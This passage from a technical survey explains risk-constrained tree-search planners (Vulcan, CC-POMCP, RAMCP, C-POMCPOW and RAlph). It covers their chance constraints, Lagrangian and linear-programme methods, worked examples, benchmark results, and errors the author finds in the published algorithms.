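Vulcan avoids the recomputation with a test that applies to each possible run separately. Take a run that stays safe to the end, and let $r_0, \dots, r_{n-1}$ be the immediate failure probabilities of its actions. Its sequence execution risk is

$$ser = \frac{1-\prod_i (1-r_i)}{\prod_i (1-r_i)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that at least one of these actions would have failed. Runs that do fail get a value of 0, and the denominator compensates for those zeros. With a single action that fails with probability 0.04, the safe run has a value of 0.04/0.96, about 0.042, and occurs with probability 0.96, so the average is 0.04 again. Ayton and Williams prove that, in general, the average of $ser$ over all runs equals the policy's execution risk. If every safe run has a value of at most Δ, the policy satisfies the limit, so the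 planner can check each run without knowing what the policy does elsewhere.

This test is stricter than the constraint. With a constant Δ of 0.01, Vulcan rejects an action that fails 2% of the time, because 0.02/0.98 is more than 0.01. It does so even in a state that only half of all runs reach. Vulcan therefore can't allow more risk in one branch because another branch has less.

Ayton and Williams soften this by letting Δ rise with expected reward, reasoning that mission designers will accept more danger for a greater gain. Under their test function $\Delta(x) = 0.002x$, a policy that earns 4 may fail in up to 0.8% of runs. Any concave function that never decreases will work. They calculate the limit from the average reward of each action along the run, not the reward the run actually collected, because otherwise one unlikely bad outcome could rule out a good action.

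Vulcan searches with UCT, the standard form of MCTS before AlphaZero, which works much like PUCT but without a network's priors. It follows each simulation to the last step and then applies the test. If the simulation fails, Vulcan deletes the last action and continues from the state before. If a state has no actions left, Vulcan also deletes the action that led there. When time runs out, a cleanup step checks the unsampled outcomes of the chosen actions and replaces any action that could lead to a violation with the next best one. The guarantee covers only the explored part of the tree. In tests, policies from very short searches appeared to earn more reward than the final policy, because the planner hadn't yet found the branches that broke the limit.

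Most of those tests use a gambling game with three machines. The player knows each machine's two possible payouts but not the odds, and each play has a 0.05% to 0.15% chance of breaking the machine and ending the game. The player may also quit for a small fixed payment per remaining turn. Ayton and Williams first ran the test with exhaustive search and compared its reward with that of the best deterministic policy from Dolgov and Durfee's mixed-integer programme. The rewards were equal in games of two plays, and exhaustive search earned 2.2% to 3.3% less in games of three to eight. At six plays, it was already about 600 times faster than the mixed-integer programme.

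Sampling saved more time. For nine plays, exhaustive search took about 18 minutes, while Vulcan found the same policy within a minute in 90% of its runs. The comparison with RAO* depended on the size of the game. RAO* was about twice as fast up to seven plays, and the two were level at eight. At ten plays, RAO* took 3,516 seconds to find the optimum, while Vulcan always had a complete policy after 310 seconds, with an average loss of 1.2%. One game with one pair of heuristics is weak evidence about RAO* in general, though the test was not rigged against a rival's method, since Williams co-authored both planners.

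In the largest test, a vehicle crossed a field with obstacles and unknown measurements. Nine moves, each with eight directions and four possible readings, give about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ histories. Vulcan returned a policy in three minutes. The vehicle went through a narrow gap between obstacles when its readings were high and stayed away when they were low. Nobody knows the optimum for a problem of this size, so the test shows that Vulcan was fast and its policy sensible, but not how much reward was lost.

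### CC-POMCP puts a price on cost

Pruning has no obvious counterpart for stochastic policies, because an action that would break the limit if always taken may be acceptable if taken a quarter of the time. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, therefore returned to the Lagrange multiplier. Their planner, CC-POMCP, adds a limit on expected cost to POMCP, a widely used tree search for partially observable problems. Nodes in POMCP's tree are histories of actions and observations. Each simulation samples a hidden state from the belief at the root and runs a black-box simulator from there, so the planner doesn't require the transition probabilities. *C-MCTS* (2023) calls the version for fully observable states CC-MCP.

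For a policy π with expected reward $V_R^\pi$ and expected cost $V_C^\pi$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_R^\pi - \lambda\,(V_C^\pi - \Delta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

If π obeys the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least as large as the policy's reward. For any price λ, the maximum of $L$ over all policies is therefore an upper bound on what a constrained agent can earn. The dual problem is to find the price that gives the lowest bound:

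$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[\,V^*_\lambda + \lambda\Delta\,\big],$$

where $V^*_\lambda$ is the best achievable expected total of reward minus λ times cost. When stochastic policies are allowed and the constrained problem has a solution, the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum exactly. Lee and colleagues show that the expression in brackets is convex and made of straight pieces, so a planner can reach the minimum by going downhill. The direction is simple. If the best policy at the current price costs more than Δ, raise the price, and if it costs less, lower it.

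In the two-action example, the bracketed expression equals $10 - 0.03\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 200$ and $2 + 0.01\lambda$ beyond it. Its lowest value is 4, at $\lambda = 200$.

Solving a whole POMDP for every trial price would take far too long, so CC-POMCP adjusts the price while the search is running. Every action at every node has two running averages, $Q_R$ for reward and $Q_C$ for cost. On the way down the tree, a simulation follows the action that maximises

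$$Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\,Q_C(h,a) + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

where $h$ is the history, $N$ counts visits and κ sets the amount of exploration. After each simulation the planner takes the action $a$ that currently looks best at the root $h_0$, without the exploration bonus, and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha_n\,\big(Q_C(h_0,a) - \Delta\big),$$

where $\alpha_n$ is a step size that shrinks over time. It then clips λ to a range that must contain the right price. This procedure is known as dual ascent.

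Once the cost estimates have settled, the risky action scores 2.04 at λ = 199, against 2 for the safe one, so the search always chooses it. Its cost of 0.04 is 0.03 above the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 201 the risky action scores 1.96 and the search never chooses it. λ then falls, but by only a third as much, because a cost of 0 is 0.01 below the limit. Near 200, λ takes about three small steps down for every large step up, so the risky action scores higher in about a quarter of the updates. This is the right mixture only as an average over the search, and the agent takes just one action when the search ends.

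CC-POMCP therefore ends with a mixing step. It collects every action whose score is close enough to the best, where "close enough" is a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h,a)}{N(h,a)}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log N(h,a^*)}{N(h,a^*)}}$$

and $a^*$ is the top action. A small linear programme then chooses the probabilities that bring the expected cost as near as possible to Δ. With one constraint and two tied actions no solver is necessary, and in the example the risky action gets its probability of 0.25.

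With 400 visits to each action and a multiple of 1, the tolerance is about 0.24, so λ has to end up within about 6 of 200 for the planner to detect the tie. Lee and colleagues require the step sizes to shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualifies, but it would raise λ from 0 to only about 0.43 after a million simulations. When costs are small probabilities, the user has to scale the steps up to match.

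The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the planner in the long run either moves λ in the right direction or is already close to the limit. The proof assumes that the planner resets the search tree after each update to λ, but the algorithm as printed keeps the tree, including averages collected under earlier values of λ.

The agent also needs a new threshold after each real action. The printed algorithm subtracts from Δ the expected cost of the actions the agent might have drawn but didn't and the immediate cost of the one it drew, then rescales the remainder. If the agent in the example gambles and survives, the remaining threshold is (0.01 − 0.25 × 0.04)/0.25 = 0, so it may take no further risk. This calculation gives the same threshold after every observation, even if the plan relied on incurring more cost after some observations than others.

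### What CC-POMCP achieved

On a toy problem in which every deterministic policy either breaks the cost limit or earns less reward than the optimum, CC-POMCP converged to the best stochastic choice. Lee and colleagues then tested it on Rocksample, in which a rover on a grid must find out which rocks are good and collect them. They assigned a cost of 1 to inspecting a rock and to actions with a negative reward, and limited the expected total cost to 1. On the smallest version, with 3,201 states, CC-POMCP had an average cost of 0.79 and, given more than two seconds of search, earned about as much reward as CALP, the leading offline solver. On the next size up, CALP broke the limit with a cost of 1.20, while CC-POMCP earned more reward at a cost of 0.56. On the largest, with over 7 million states, CC-POMCP met the limit with a cost of 0.69, and there is no result for CALP.

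The CC-POMCP experiments also included a simple baseline that ran ordinary POMCP and blocked any action whose estimated cost exceeded the threshold. It did very badly, with costs between about 13 and 16 on Rocksample. Early in a search, nearly every action looks too costly, and the baseline acts at random when all of them are blocked. Beating it is weak evidence of CC-POMCP's quality, but its failure is a good reason not to use a noisy cost estimate as a hard filter.

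In the video game Pong, the agent incurred a cost for moving its paddle away from the middle of the screen. The scores below list the agent's points first.

| Cost threshold | CC-POMCP cost | CC-POMCP score | Baseline cost | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no real limit) | 133.0 | 21.0–0.0 | 136.7 | 21.0–0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7–1.4 | 110.9 | 3.9–18.9 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 20.7–2.8 | 130.4 | 0.6–21.0 |
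| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2–13.2 | 131.4 | 0.5–21.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2–20.1 | 131.4 | 0.5–21.0 |

CC-POMCP keeps cost close to the threshold down to 30, and halving the threshold from 100 to 50 barely lowers the agent's score. At 20, the agent loses nearly every rally and still exceeds the threshold by about a quarter. The method can't prevent this because λ only penalizes cost. If λ hasn't risen far enough when the search ends, the agent still acts on its current value.

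These costs are also discounted, as CC-POMCP's model requires, which is harmless for a paddle's position but would understate the probability of a crash.

### RAMCP searches first and applies the limit afterwards

Chatterjee and colleagues' planner, RAMCP, maximises the expected total discounted reward while keeping the probability of failure at or below Δ, without needing a penalty weight. A run fails if its total discounted reward ends up below a floor that the user sets. This condition can be expressed as a set of failure states if the state also records the step number and the reward so far.

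The search is ordinary POMCP, which picks actions by average reward plus an exploration bonus and ignores the limit altogether. RAMCP adds a second tree alongside. Whenever a simulation finishes at or above the floor, the planner copies its whole history into this explicit tree and computes the exact beliefs and probabilities along it. Each node $h$ in the explicit tree has a number $U(h)$, an upper bound on the lowest failure probability that the agent could achieve from there. The bound is 0 at the end of a successful history and 1 for anything not yet in the tree. The planner works backwards with

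$$U(h,a) = 1 - \sum_o p(o \mid h,a)\,\big(1-U(hao)\big), \qquad U(h) = \min_a U(h,a),$$

where $hao$ is the history after taking action $a$ and observing $o$. If an action at the last step leads to one of three observations with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the search has found successes after the first two, then $U$ is 0.01. RAO* starts with an optimistic estimate of risk and corrects it upwards, while RAMCP starts by assuming certain failure and corrects it downwards, so stopping early can't make a plan look safer than it is.

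When the time is up, RAMCP treats the explicit tree as a small CMDP. It adds the missing observations as leaves, counts them as failures when applying the limit, and estimates their reward from the earlier simulations. It then solves the linear programme over the tree's state-action frequencies. The solution gives the probabilities for the first action (0.25 and 0.75 in the two-action example) and a failure probability for each observation that may follow. The agent draws an action, receives an observation, and uses that observation's failure probability as its remaining threshold.

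If $U$ at the root is above Δ, the planner has not found an acceptable policy, so it minimises risk instead and can report that it is doing so. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the root's bound is $u$ after the first search, the rest of the run fails with probability at most $\max(u, \Delta)$. CC-POMCP has no comparable guarantee for a search that stops early.

The guarantee is only useful if $u$ gets small, which takes many successful histories when runs are long. If the most likely observation at each of 30 steps has a probability of 0.9, a single successful history covers $0.9^{30}$ of the possibilities, about 4%, and leaves the bound at 0.96. The search also doesn't target safe histories, so it finds them only if they have high rewards or exploration happens to reach them. Chatterjee and colleagues name the exact belief updates as the main obstacle to speed and suggest approximating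 them with samples, which would weaken the guarantees.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on mazes in which a robot earns rewards for tasks that may go wrong, while traps sometimes spin it around. The largest maze had 67,584 states, 43 possible observations and runs of 30 steps. The planner had 5 seconds before the first move and 0.1 seconds before each later one. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each limit. Average reward mostly fell as the limit tightened, and they attributed the exceptions to searches that were too short to get close to the optimum.

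Their most striking result concerns randomisation. They solved the same sampled CMDPs once with stochastic and once with deterministic policies.

| Maze | Failure limit | Stochastic reward | Deterministic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,584 states | 41% | 1,166.8 | 645.0 |
| 7,680 states | 30% | 695.8 | 107.5 |

Allowing the agent to randomise nearly doubled its reward in the first maze and multiplied it by more than six in the second, so the gap is not limited to the two-action example. But these limits allow the robot to fail in at least 30% of its runs, and the paper highlights these two cases to show how large the difference can be. We therefore can't use them to estimate the gap at a limit of 1%.

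### Continuous actions and observations

All four planners work with finite lists of actions and outcomes. If a steering angle can take any value, UCT can't try every action once. If a sensor reading can take any value, hardly any two simulations pass through the same node, so the tree never gets deep. Progressive widening, a common remedy, allows a node with $N$ visits at most about $kN^{\beta}$ children, with β below 1. With $k = 1$ and β = 0.5, a node has up to 10 children after 100 visits and 20 after 400. Later simulations have to reuse existing children, so the tree grows deeper as well as wider.

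In 2023 Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer combined this widening with CC-POMCP's dual ascent. They applied the widening to both actions and observations, and added constraints to several existing planners for continuous problems to produce C-POMCPOW, C-POMCP-DPW and others. As before, a single multiplier λ applies to the whole tree and is updated from the cost estimate at the root.

Two papers from 2024 criticise this design. One of them, *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, gives a small problem in which a search with a single Lagrange multiplier never explores the best sequence of actions, because reaching the best node requires a different strategy from the search's initial one. The proposed fix gives each history its own multiplier. A new node starts with its parent's multiplier, which the planner then adjusts according to the costs in the subtree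 below. The exact linear programme needs only one multiplier per constraint for the whole problem, so the local multipliers correct how the search explores rather than the underlying duality.

The other objection applies to CC-POMCP as well. Each cost estimate in the tree averages over all the simulations that passed through that point, including those that tried poor actions in order to explore. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) argues that this is harmful when the constraint is about safety. Suppose the agent will choose a risk-free action at some later decision, but a quarter of the simulations tried an action there that fails 4% of the time. The planner then estimates a 1% risk for a policy whose real risk is 0, and raises the penalty on risk unnecessarily. It can also underestimate risk, if exploratory simulations try safer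 actions than the agent will take. More simulations shrink both errors, but an agent that has to act within a second may not have time for them.

The estimates are even rougher below the edge of the tree. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) points out that CC-POMCP and its continuous versions estimate costs with rollouts, which simulate onwards under a fixed, often random, policy. A robot that moves at random crashes far more often than one that steers around obstacles, so the first cost estimates for a new branch can be badly wrong even when the simulator is perfect.

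## RAlph, 2020: the AlphaZero loop with a risk estimate

RAlph, whose name combines "risk" and "Alpha", applies a failure limit throughout the AlphaZero loop, including during training. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues described it in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020). They took RAMCP's idea of solving a linear programme over the search tree and added a predictor that learns from finished runs.

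The limit is a chance constraint on risk, the probability of ever failing. A run earns no reward after it fails. If no policy meets the limit, the agent should first minimize risk and only then consider reward.

In a poster on the method, Brázdil and colleagues use a small maze to show the conflict between reward and risk. Each step reduces the reward by 5, a piece of gold adds 100, and a trap on the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.2. The long route avoids the trap but has an expected reward of 35, against 62 for the short one, so an agent that only maximises reward takes the short route. If the risk of losing the robot is limited to 10%, the best strategy is to take each route half the time, for an expected reward of 48.5.

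### A third prediction, and a search that ignores it

AlphaZero's network has two outputs. RAlph's predictor has three:

$$f_\theta(s) = (v, r, \mathbf{p}).$$

Here $v$ is the expected discounted reward and $r$ is the probability of failure, both from state $s$ onwards, and $\mathbf{p}$ contains the prior probabilities of the actions. All three describe one policy, roughly the one the agent has been following in training.

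Each decision starts with a tree search. As in CC-POMCP, the nodes are histories rather than states. At a node $h$, a simulation follows the action that maximises

$$\frac{V_a - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}} + C\,p_a\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a+1}},$$

where $V_a$ is the average reward of simulations that took action $a$ there, $N$ and $N_a$ count visits, and $C$ sets the amount of exploration. The fraction gives the worst action at the node a score of 0 and the best a score of 1, so the same $C$ works whether rewards are around 1 or around 1,000.

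This formula does not include the risk estimate $r$, so within the tree, an action with a high average reward and a high chance of disaster still gets most of the simulations, as it would in AlphaZero. Only the priors can steer the search away from such an action, and only after training has lowered its prior.

When a simulation reaches a leaf, RAlph adds a child for every action and every possible outcome of that action, and fills in the predictor's estimates for each. In the test mazes, the robot can turn left, turn right or move forward, and a forward move may slip to either side, so one expansion adds at most five nodes. Failure states get a risk of 1 and a future reward of 0. If a run reaches the step limit without failing, both are 0.

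### The linear programme over the tree

After the simulations, RAlph works out what to do by solving a linear programme. The variable $x_h$ is the probability that the agent's plan leads to node $h$, and $x_{h,a}$ is the probability that it leads to $h$ and then takes action $a$. Let $\rho(h)$ be the discounted reward collected on the way to $h$ and $|h|$ the number of steps. The programme is

$$\max \sum_{h \text{ leaf}} x_h\,\big(\rho(h) + \gamma^{|h|} v_h\big)$$

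subject to

$$x_{\text{root}} = 1, \qquad x_h = \sum_a x_{h,a} \;\text{ for every } h \text{ that is not a leaf},$$

$$x_{hat} = x_{h,a}\,T(t \mid h,a), \qquad \sum_{h \text{ leaf}} x_h\,r_h \le \Delta,$$

with every variable between 0 and 1. The node $hat$ is the one reached from $h$ by taking action $a$ and arriving in state $t$.

These are the flow equations of the state-action programme, restricted to the tree. A run visits each node at most once, so the expected number of visits is a probability. The tree also removes the difficulty with mixed discount factors, because every node has a known depth and the programme can discount the reward but not the risk. The programme stays small even if a maze has millions of states, since a hundred simulations add at most about 500 nodes.

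The agent draws its action from the probabilities $x_{\text{root},a}$ unless Δ = 1. In that case there is nothing to constrain, so RAlph skips the programme and selects by visit count, much like AlphaZero.

Brázdil and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has a start state $s$, a failure state $t$ and a harmless end state $u$. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads back to $s$ or to $t$ with probability 1/2 each. Action $b$ gives no reward and leads to $u$. The discount factor is 0.95 and Δ = 0.6. After one simulation, the tree has three leaves. The predictor's current estimates are a future reward of 1 and a risk of 0.4 for $s$, and a reward of 0 and a risk of 0.1 for $u$.

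| Leaf | Probability | Reward, including the prediction | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$, back to $s$ | $0.5\,x_a$ | 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95 | 0.4 |
| Action $a$, failure | $0.5\,x_a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Action $b$, end in $u$ | $x_b$ | 0 | 0.1 |

Always playing $a$ would earn 1.475 at a risk of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, which is over the limit of 0.6. Always playing $b$ would earn 0 at a risk of 0.1. If the agent plays $a$ with probability $x_a$ and $b$ otherwise, the limit requires $0.7x_a + 0.1(1-x_a) \le 0.6$, so $x_a$ can be at most 5/6. The programme therefore sets $x_a$ to 5/6, for an estimated reward of 5/6 × 1.475, or about 1.23. On the same estimates, a deterministic agent would have to play $b$ and earn nothing.

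But the predictor's numbers are wrong. The state $u$ carries no risk, and neither does $s$ if the agent plays $b$ there. Action $a$ therefore carries a risk of only 0.5, so the agent can always play it first. If it survives, it can play $a$ once more with probability 0.4, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.6. This is the best policy, and it earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 1.19. The programme's predicted return was slightly higher than any acceptable policy can earn, and its first move was wrong.

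According to an extended abstract by Brázdil and colleagues, the programme would return the optimal policy if a perfect oracle replaced the predictor. But the oracle would need more input than the state. At the first decision, the right estimates for returning to $s$ are a reward of 0.4 and a risk of 0.2, because the agent will gamble again with probability 0.4. At the second decision, the tree contains $s$ as a leaf again, but the right estimates are now 0 and 0, because the agent will have used up its threshold and must play $b$. RAlph's predictor takes only the state as input, so it can't return both answers. It learns an average over the thresholds the agent had left when it passed through that state in training. The error has a small effect in this example, since an agent with the first pair of estimates would play $a$ with probability 1/3 at the second decision instead of 0.4. The effect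 could be much larger in a task where the right behaviour changes sharply with the remaining threshold.

### Updating the remaining threshold

The paper's second example continues the first. The agent has selected action $a$ and returned to $s$. If $r_1$ is its risk from here on, the risk at the start was 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × $r_1$. Keeping this at or below 0.6 requires $r_1 \le 0.2$, so the remaining threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2. It falls because half of the runs that began like this one have failed, and those failures count against the limit even though the agent survived in this run.

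To do this in general, RAlph needs an estimate $\tau(h)$ of the risk at each child of the root. Write $q(h)$ for the probability of reaching that child, counting both the agent's lottery and chance. A correct update subtracts what the other outcomes contribute and divides by the probability of the outcome that happened:

$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta - \sum_{h' \ne h} q(h')\,\tau(h')}{q(h)}.$$

The printed algorithm instead subtracts the sum of the other $\tau$ values and divides by $\tau(h)$, without using the outcome probabilities. In the example this gives (0.6 − 1 − 0.1)/0.4 = −1.25, which is meaningless as a threshold. The printed line would also divide by zero whenever the agent reached a state from which it could stay perfectly safe. Restoring the probabilities gives (0.6 − 0.5 × 1)/0.5 = 0.2, which matches the example. The omission is probably a slip, because the paper's risk check for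 exploration does weight each $\tau$ by a probability. The version Brázdil and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings contains the same line, so anyone implementing RAlph from the paper has to correct it.

The example also leaves out the agent's random choice between $a$ and $b$. If the agent chose $a$ with probability 5/6, it lands in $s$ with probability 5/12, in failure with probability 5/12 and in $u$ with probability 1/6. The remaining threshold is then (0.6 − 5/12 − 1/6 × 0.1)/(5/12) = 0.4. The larger threshold, 0.4, is correct for the mixture because the runs in which the agent chose $b$ used less than their share of the allowed risk. A threshold of 0.2 would also keep the agent within the limit, but the estimated total risk would be only about 0.52.

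The choice of $\tau$ causes a deeper problem. In their experiments, Brázdil and colleagues used what they call the optimistic estimate, the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from that child. RAlph finds it with a second linear programme that minimises $\sum x_h r_h$ over the subtree. But the agent may not follow the safest policy there. For example, with a risk threshold of 0.01, a harmless action might lead to one of two equally likely states, each with a safe option. Whichever state the agent reaches, the update assumes that it would have taken no risk in the other, and raises the threshold to (0.01 − 0.5 × 0)/0.5 = 0.02. The agent can then take a 2% risk in either state, and so fail in 2% of all runs. Each further chance event of this kind would raise the threshold again. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a planner built around an update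 that can't raise the expected threshold in this way.

### When no plan fits, and how the agent explores

Sometimes the linear programme has no solution, either because no policy meets the risk limit Δ or because the risk estimates are too high. RAlph then computes the lowest risk achievable in the current tree, makes that the new Δ, and solves again. If the limit is 0.05 and the safest plan in the tree has an estimated risk of 0.08, the agent continues with a limit of 0.08. RAMCP also falls back on the safest plan, but it counts everything unexplored as a failure. RAlph uses the predictor to estimate the risk of the unexplored parts, so if its estimates are too low, the fallback may not start when it should.

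During training the agent also has to try actions that it currently considers inferior. AlphaZero does this with noisy priors and sampled moves, without considering risk. RAlph explores with a probability that the user sets in advance as a function of how many decisions the agent has made. When it explores, it makes each action's probability proportional to an exponential of its old probability, which usually flattens the distribution. If the estimated risk of the new distribution exceeds Δ, RAlph replaces it with the nearest one, by squared distance, that meets the limit.

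In the two-action problem with Δ = 0.01, the programme plays the risky action with probability 0.25. The exponential step raises this to about 0.38, for a failure probability of 1.5%, and the correction then brings it back to 0.25. Exploration therefore doesn't change the probabilities when the limit is already tight and there are only two actions. With more actions, it can move probability between those of similar risk. The correction makes the training runs safer, but if the predictor overestimates an action's risk, that action will rarely be tried and there will be little data to correct the estimate.

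If the programme had no solution until RAlph relaxed Δ, Brázdil and colleagues assume that the predictions are too pessimistic and let an exploring agent choose actions in proportion to their search scores, which ignore risk. The risk limit therefore doesn't cover all of training, which is acceptable for a robot that trains in a simulator but not for one that trains on a factory floor.

### What the predictor learns from

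Each finished run provides three training targets for every step $i$. The reward target is the discounted reward from that step to the end,

$$G_i = \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i} \rho_j,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the reward at step $j$. (The paper prints the exponent with its sign reversed.) The risk target is 1 if the run failed at step $i$ or later and 0 if it did not. The policy target is the distribution from which the agent drew its action.

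The third target is the set of action probabilities from the linear programme. AlphaZero trains on visit counts instead, which reinforces a reckless action if the search favours it. In RAlph, the linear programme may give that action a probability of 0.05 even if it took 80% of the simulations, and the predictor learns the 0.05. Over many runs, the learned priors bring the risk limit into the search, even though the search formula has no risk term.

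The predictor itself is a table with one row per state. After each batch of runs, RAlph averages the three targets over all visits to a state and moves the stored values part of the way towards the averages:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\tilde{\theta} - \theta).$$

If a batch passes through a state 50 times and the run later fails in 3 of those cases, the risk target is 0.06. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a stored value of 0.10 becomes 0.096.

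Averaging zeros and ones takes many samples to detect a small risk. If the true probability of failing from some state is 1%, there is about a 60% chance that 50 independent visits contain no failure. The target for that state is then 0, and the linear programme treats the state as perfectly safe. The estimates also include the effects of the agent's exploratory actions.

### Tests against RAMCP

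Most of the tests took place in four mazes, Hallway 1 to 4, which Brázdil and colleagues adapted from a standard benchmark by letting the robot see its exact position. The robot receives a small penalty for every step and a reward for gold, and each trap has a chance of destroying it. Hallway 4 has by far the most states, although it measures only five cells by five. Its state records which pieces of gold the robot has taken, so each piece doubles the number of states. The total of 6,553,600 matches 25 cells, 4 headings and 16 pieces of gold.

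The other two tests were random walks that model an investor. At each step the agent chooses between a safer bet and a riskier one with a higher average gain, and it fails if its wealth runs out. A small penalty per step encourages it to reach a target level of wealth quickly.

For comparison, they wrote a version of RAMCP that handles failure states and shares as much code with RAlph as possible. Each method played 1,000 runs per setting, with a one-hour limit. RAlph trained beforehand on 23 parallel threads. The table shows the results at comparable numbers of simulations per decision, from 25 in Hallway 1 to 100 in Hallway 3.

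| Task | States | Δ | RAMCP reward | RAMCP failures | RAlph reward | RAlph failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 1 | 20 | 0 | 12.8 | 0% | 40.0 | 0% |
| Hallway 1 | 20 | 10% | 30.8 | 8.2% | 46.8 | 9.4% |
| Hallway 1 | 20 | 25% | 45.1 | 19.3% | 52.4 | 19.6% |
| Hallway 2 | 44 | 10% | timed out | – | 65.8 | 7.5% |
| Hallway 3 | 1,136 | 10% | 93.2 | 64.9% | 281.7 | 0.1% |
| Hallway 4 | 6,553,600 | 10% | timed out | – | 1,311.1 | 6.2% |
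| Random walk | 50 | 5% | 17.8 | 23.4% | 23.3 | 3.5% |
| Random walk | 200 | 5% | timed out | – | 97.3 | 0.7% |

RAlph stayed below the limit in every row. In Hallway 1 it failed in 94 of 1,000 runs, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way, so its true failure rate there may be slightly above 10%. Training took less than 15 minutes even in Hallway 4.

The difference was largest on Hallway 3. Under a 10% limit, RAMCP failed in about 65% of runs and RAlph in 0.1%. When RAMCP's robot survived, it earned about 279, nearly as much as RAlph's. With five times as many simulations per decision, RAMCP still failed in 41% of runs. RAlph with 50 simulations failed in 1%, and over the whole experiment, including training, it created about 170 times fewer tree nodes than RAMCP. RAMCP starts every search with no information about where the walls and traps are, and its robot often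 hit walls or went in circles. Its guarantee doesn't help here, because it only limits failures to the level that the first search could prove, and 100 simulations probably prove very little in a maze this size.

But this result comes from learning rather than from the constraint. With Δ = 1, which switches off the linear programme, RAlph failed in only 0.5% of its Hallway 3 runs and earned 280. The good routes through this maze are evidently safe, so an agent that has learned them hardly needs a risk limit.

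Hallway 1 is a better test of the constraint, because the failure rate there follows Δ. It also shows the agent randomising. With Δ = 0, every run earned exactly 40, and with Δ = 25%, every surviving run earned exactly 70. With Δ = 10%, the surviving runs averaged 53.7, with about the spread expected from a mixture of 40s and 70s. This fits an agent that takes the risky route in about half of its runs. Its average reward of 46.8 is 17% more than it would earn by always taking the safe route.

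The results in Hallway 2 were similar. As Δ rose from 0% to 10% to 100%, failures rose from 0% to 7.5% to 13.6%, and the reward rose from 61.0 to 65.8 to 70.1. In Hallway 4, however, the reward was lower without a limit (1,276) than with a limit of 10% (1,311). Removing the limit can't reduce the reward of an optimal agent, so the unconstrained learner had not found the best policy. It had trained for 26 seconds, while the constrained one had trained for nearly 14 minutes.

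Brázdil and colleagues suggest that a tight risk limit can also speed up learning, since a cautious agent explores a smaller part of the problem. Their results in Hallway 3 support this, as RAlph created 8 million nodes with Δ = 0 and 43 million with Δ = 1. But it created more nodes with Δ = 0 than with Δ = 1 in Hallway 2 (30 million against 9 million) and Hallway 4 (108 million against 54 million). They claim only that RAlph may find a solution faster when the risky routes are also inferior, which seems to be the case only in Hallway 3 among these three mazes.

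RAlph also learned behaviour less obvious than choosing between two routes. In one small maze with Δ = 0, the robot can't drive straight towards the gold, because a slip to the side could put it in the trap. The safe policy is to circle through four cells until a harmless slip on another side of the loop carries the robot past the dangerous spot. RAlph found this policy, though only after some parameter tuning. In the random walk, it bet cautiously when its wealth was low and more boldly later, and it learned that the safer bet is better again at certain levels just below the target.

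None of these tests used a limit between 0 and 5%, so they don't show how well RAlph would keep to a limit of 1%. The paper also doesn't report how much results varied between separate training runs, and this variation could be large. RAlph has many settings that substantially affect its performance, according to Petrák's master's thesis, *Black-Box Hyperparameter Tuning for Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2021), written at Masaryk University in Brno, where RAlph was partly developed.

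### A table instead of a network

RAlph as tested uses a table in place of AlphaZero's neural network. Brázdil and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept and say that any predictor would do, with gradient descent in place of the averaging step. The choice of predictor matters more than this suggests. A table treats two states as unrelated even if they differ only in one piece of gold on the far side of the maze, so the agent has to learn the danger of the same trap separately for each state. A network can apply what it has learned from one state to similar ones, and a problem as large as Go would be intractable without this. But it can also assign a low risk to a dangerous state because that state resembles many safe ones. The experiments used only the table, so they can't show how RAlph's linear programme would handle such errors.

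The predictor also leaves RAlph without formal guarantees, as its developers acknowledge. The linear programme enforces the risk limit exactly, but it uses estimated risks, and nothing bounds the error in those estimates. Brázdil and colleagues recommend an exact method from 2012 when a guarantee matters more than handling large problems. That method solves linear programmes over the whole state space, and the largest problem reported for it had 5,625 states.

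RAlph also needs the exact probability of every outcome of every action, both to add children to the tree and to write the flow equations. CC-POMCP only needs a simulator that produces one outcome at a time. RAlph's requirement is easy to meet for a maze with known slip probabilities, but a designer who has only a physics simulator or a recording of past runs would first have to estimate the probabilities, which adds another source of error to the risk estimate.

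Follow-up work at Brno kept RAlph's existing design. Besides Petrák's tuning, Schneider tested additions to RAlph in a Slovak thesis on heuristics for planning with limited risk, *Heuristiky pre pravdepodobnostné plánovanie s obmedzeným riskom* (2021). No version with a neural network appears to have followed. In 2024, Kurečka and colleagues, including RAlph's co-author Petr Novotný, still listed learned function approximators as future work for their own planner. The same year, *ConstrainedZero* used neural networks to estimate failure probabilities, but with deterministic policies and without RAlph's linear programme.

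## Competing against one's own record: MuZero for video compression, 2022

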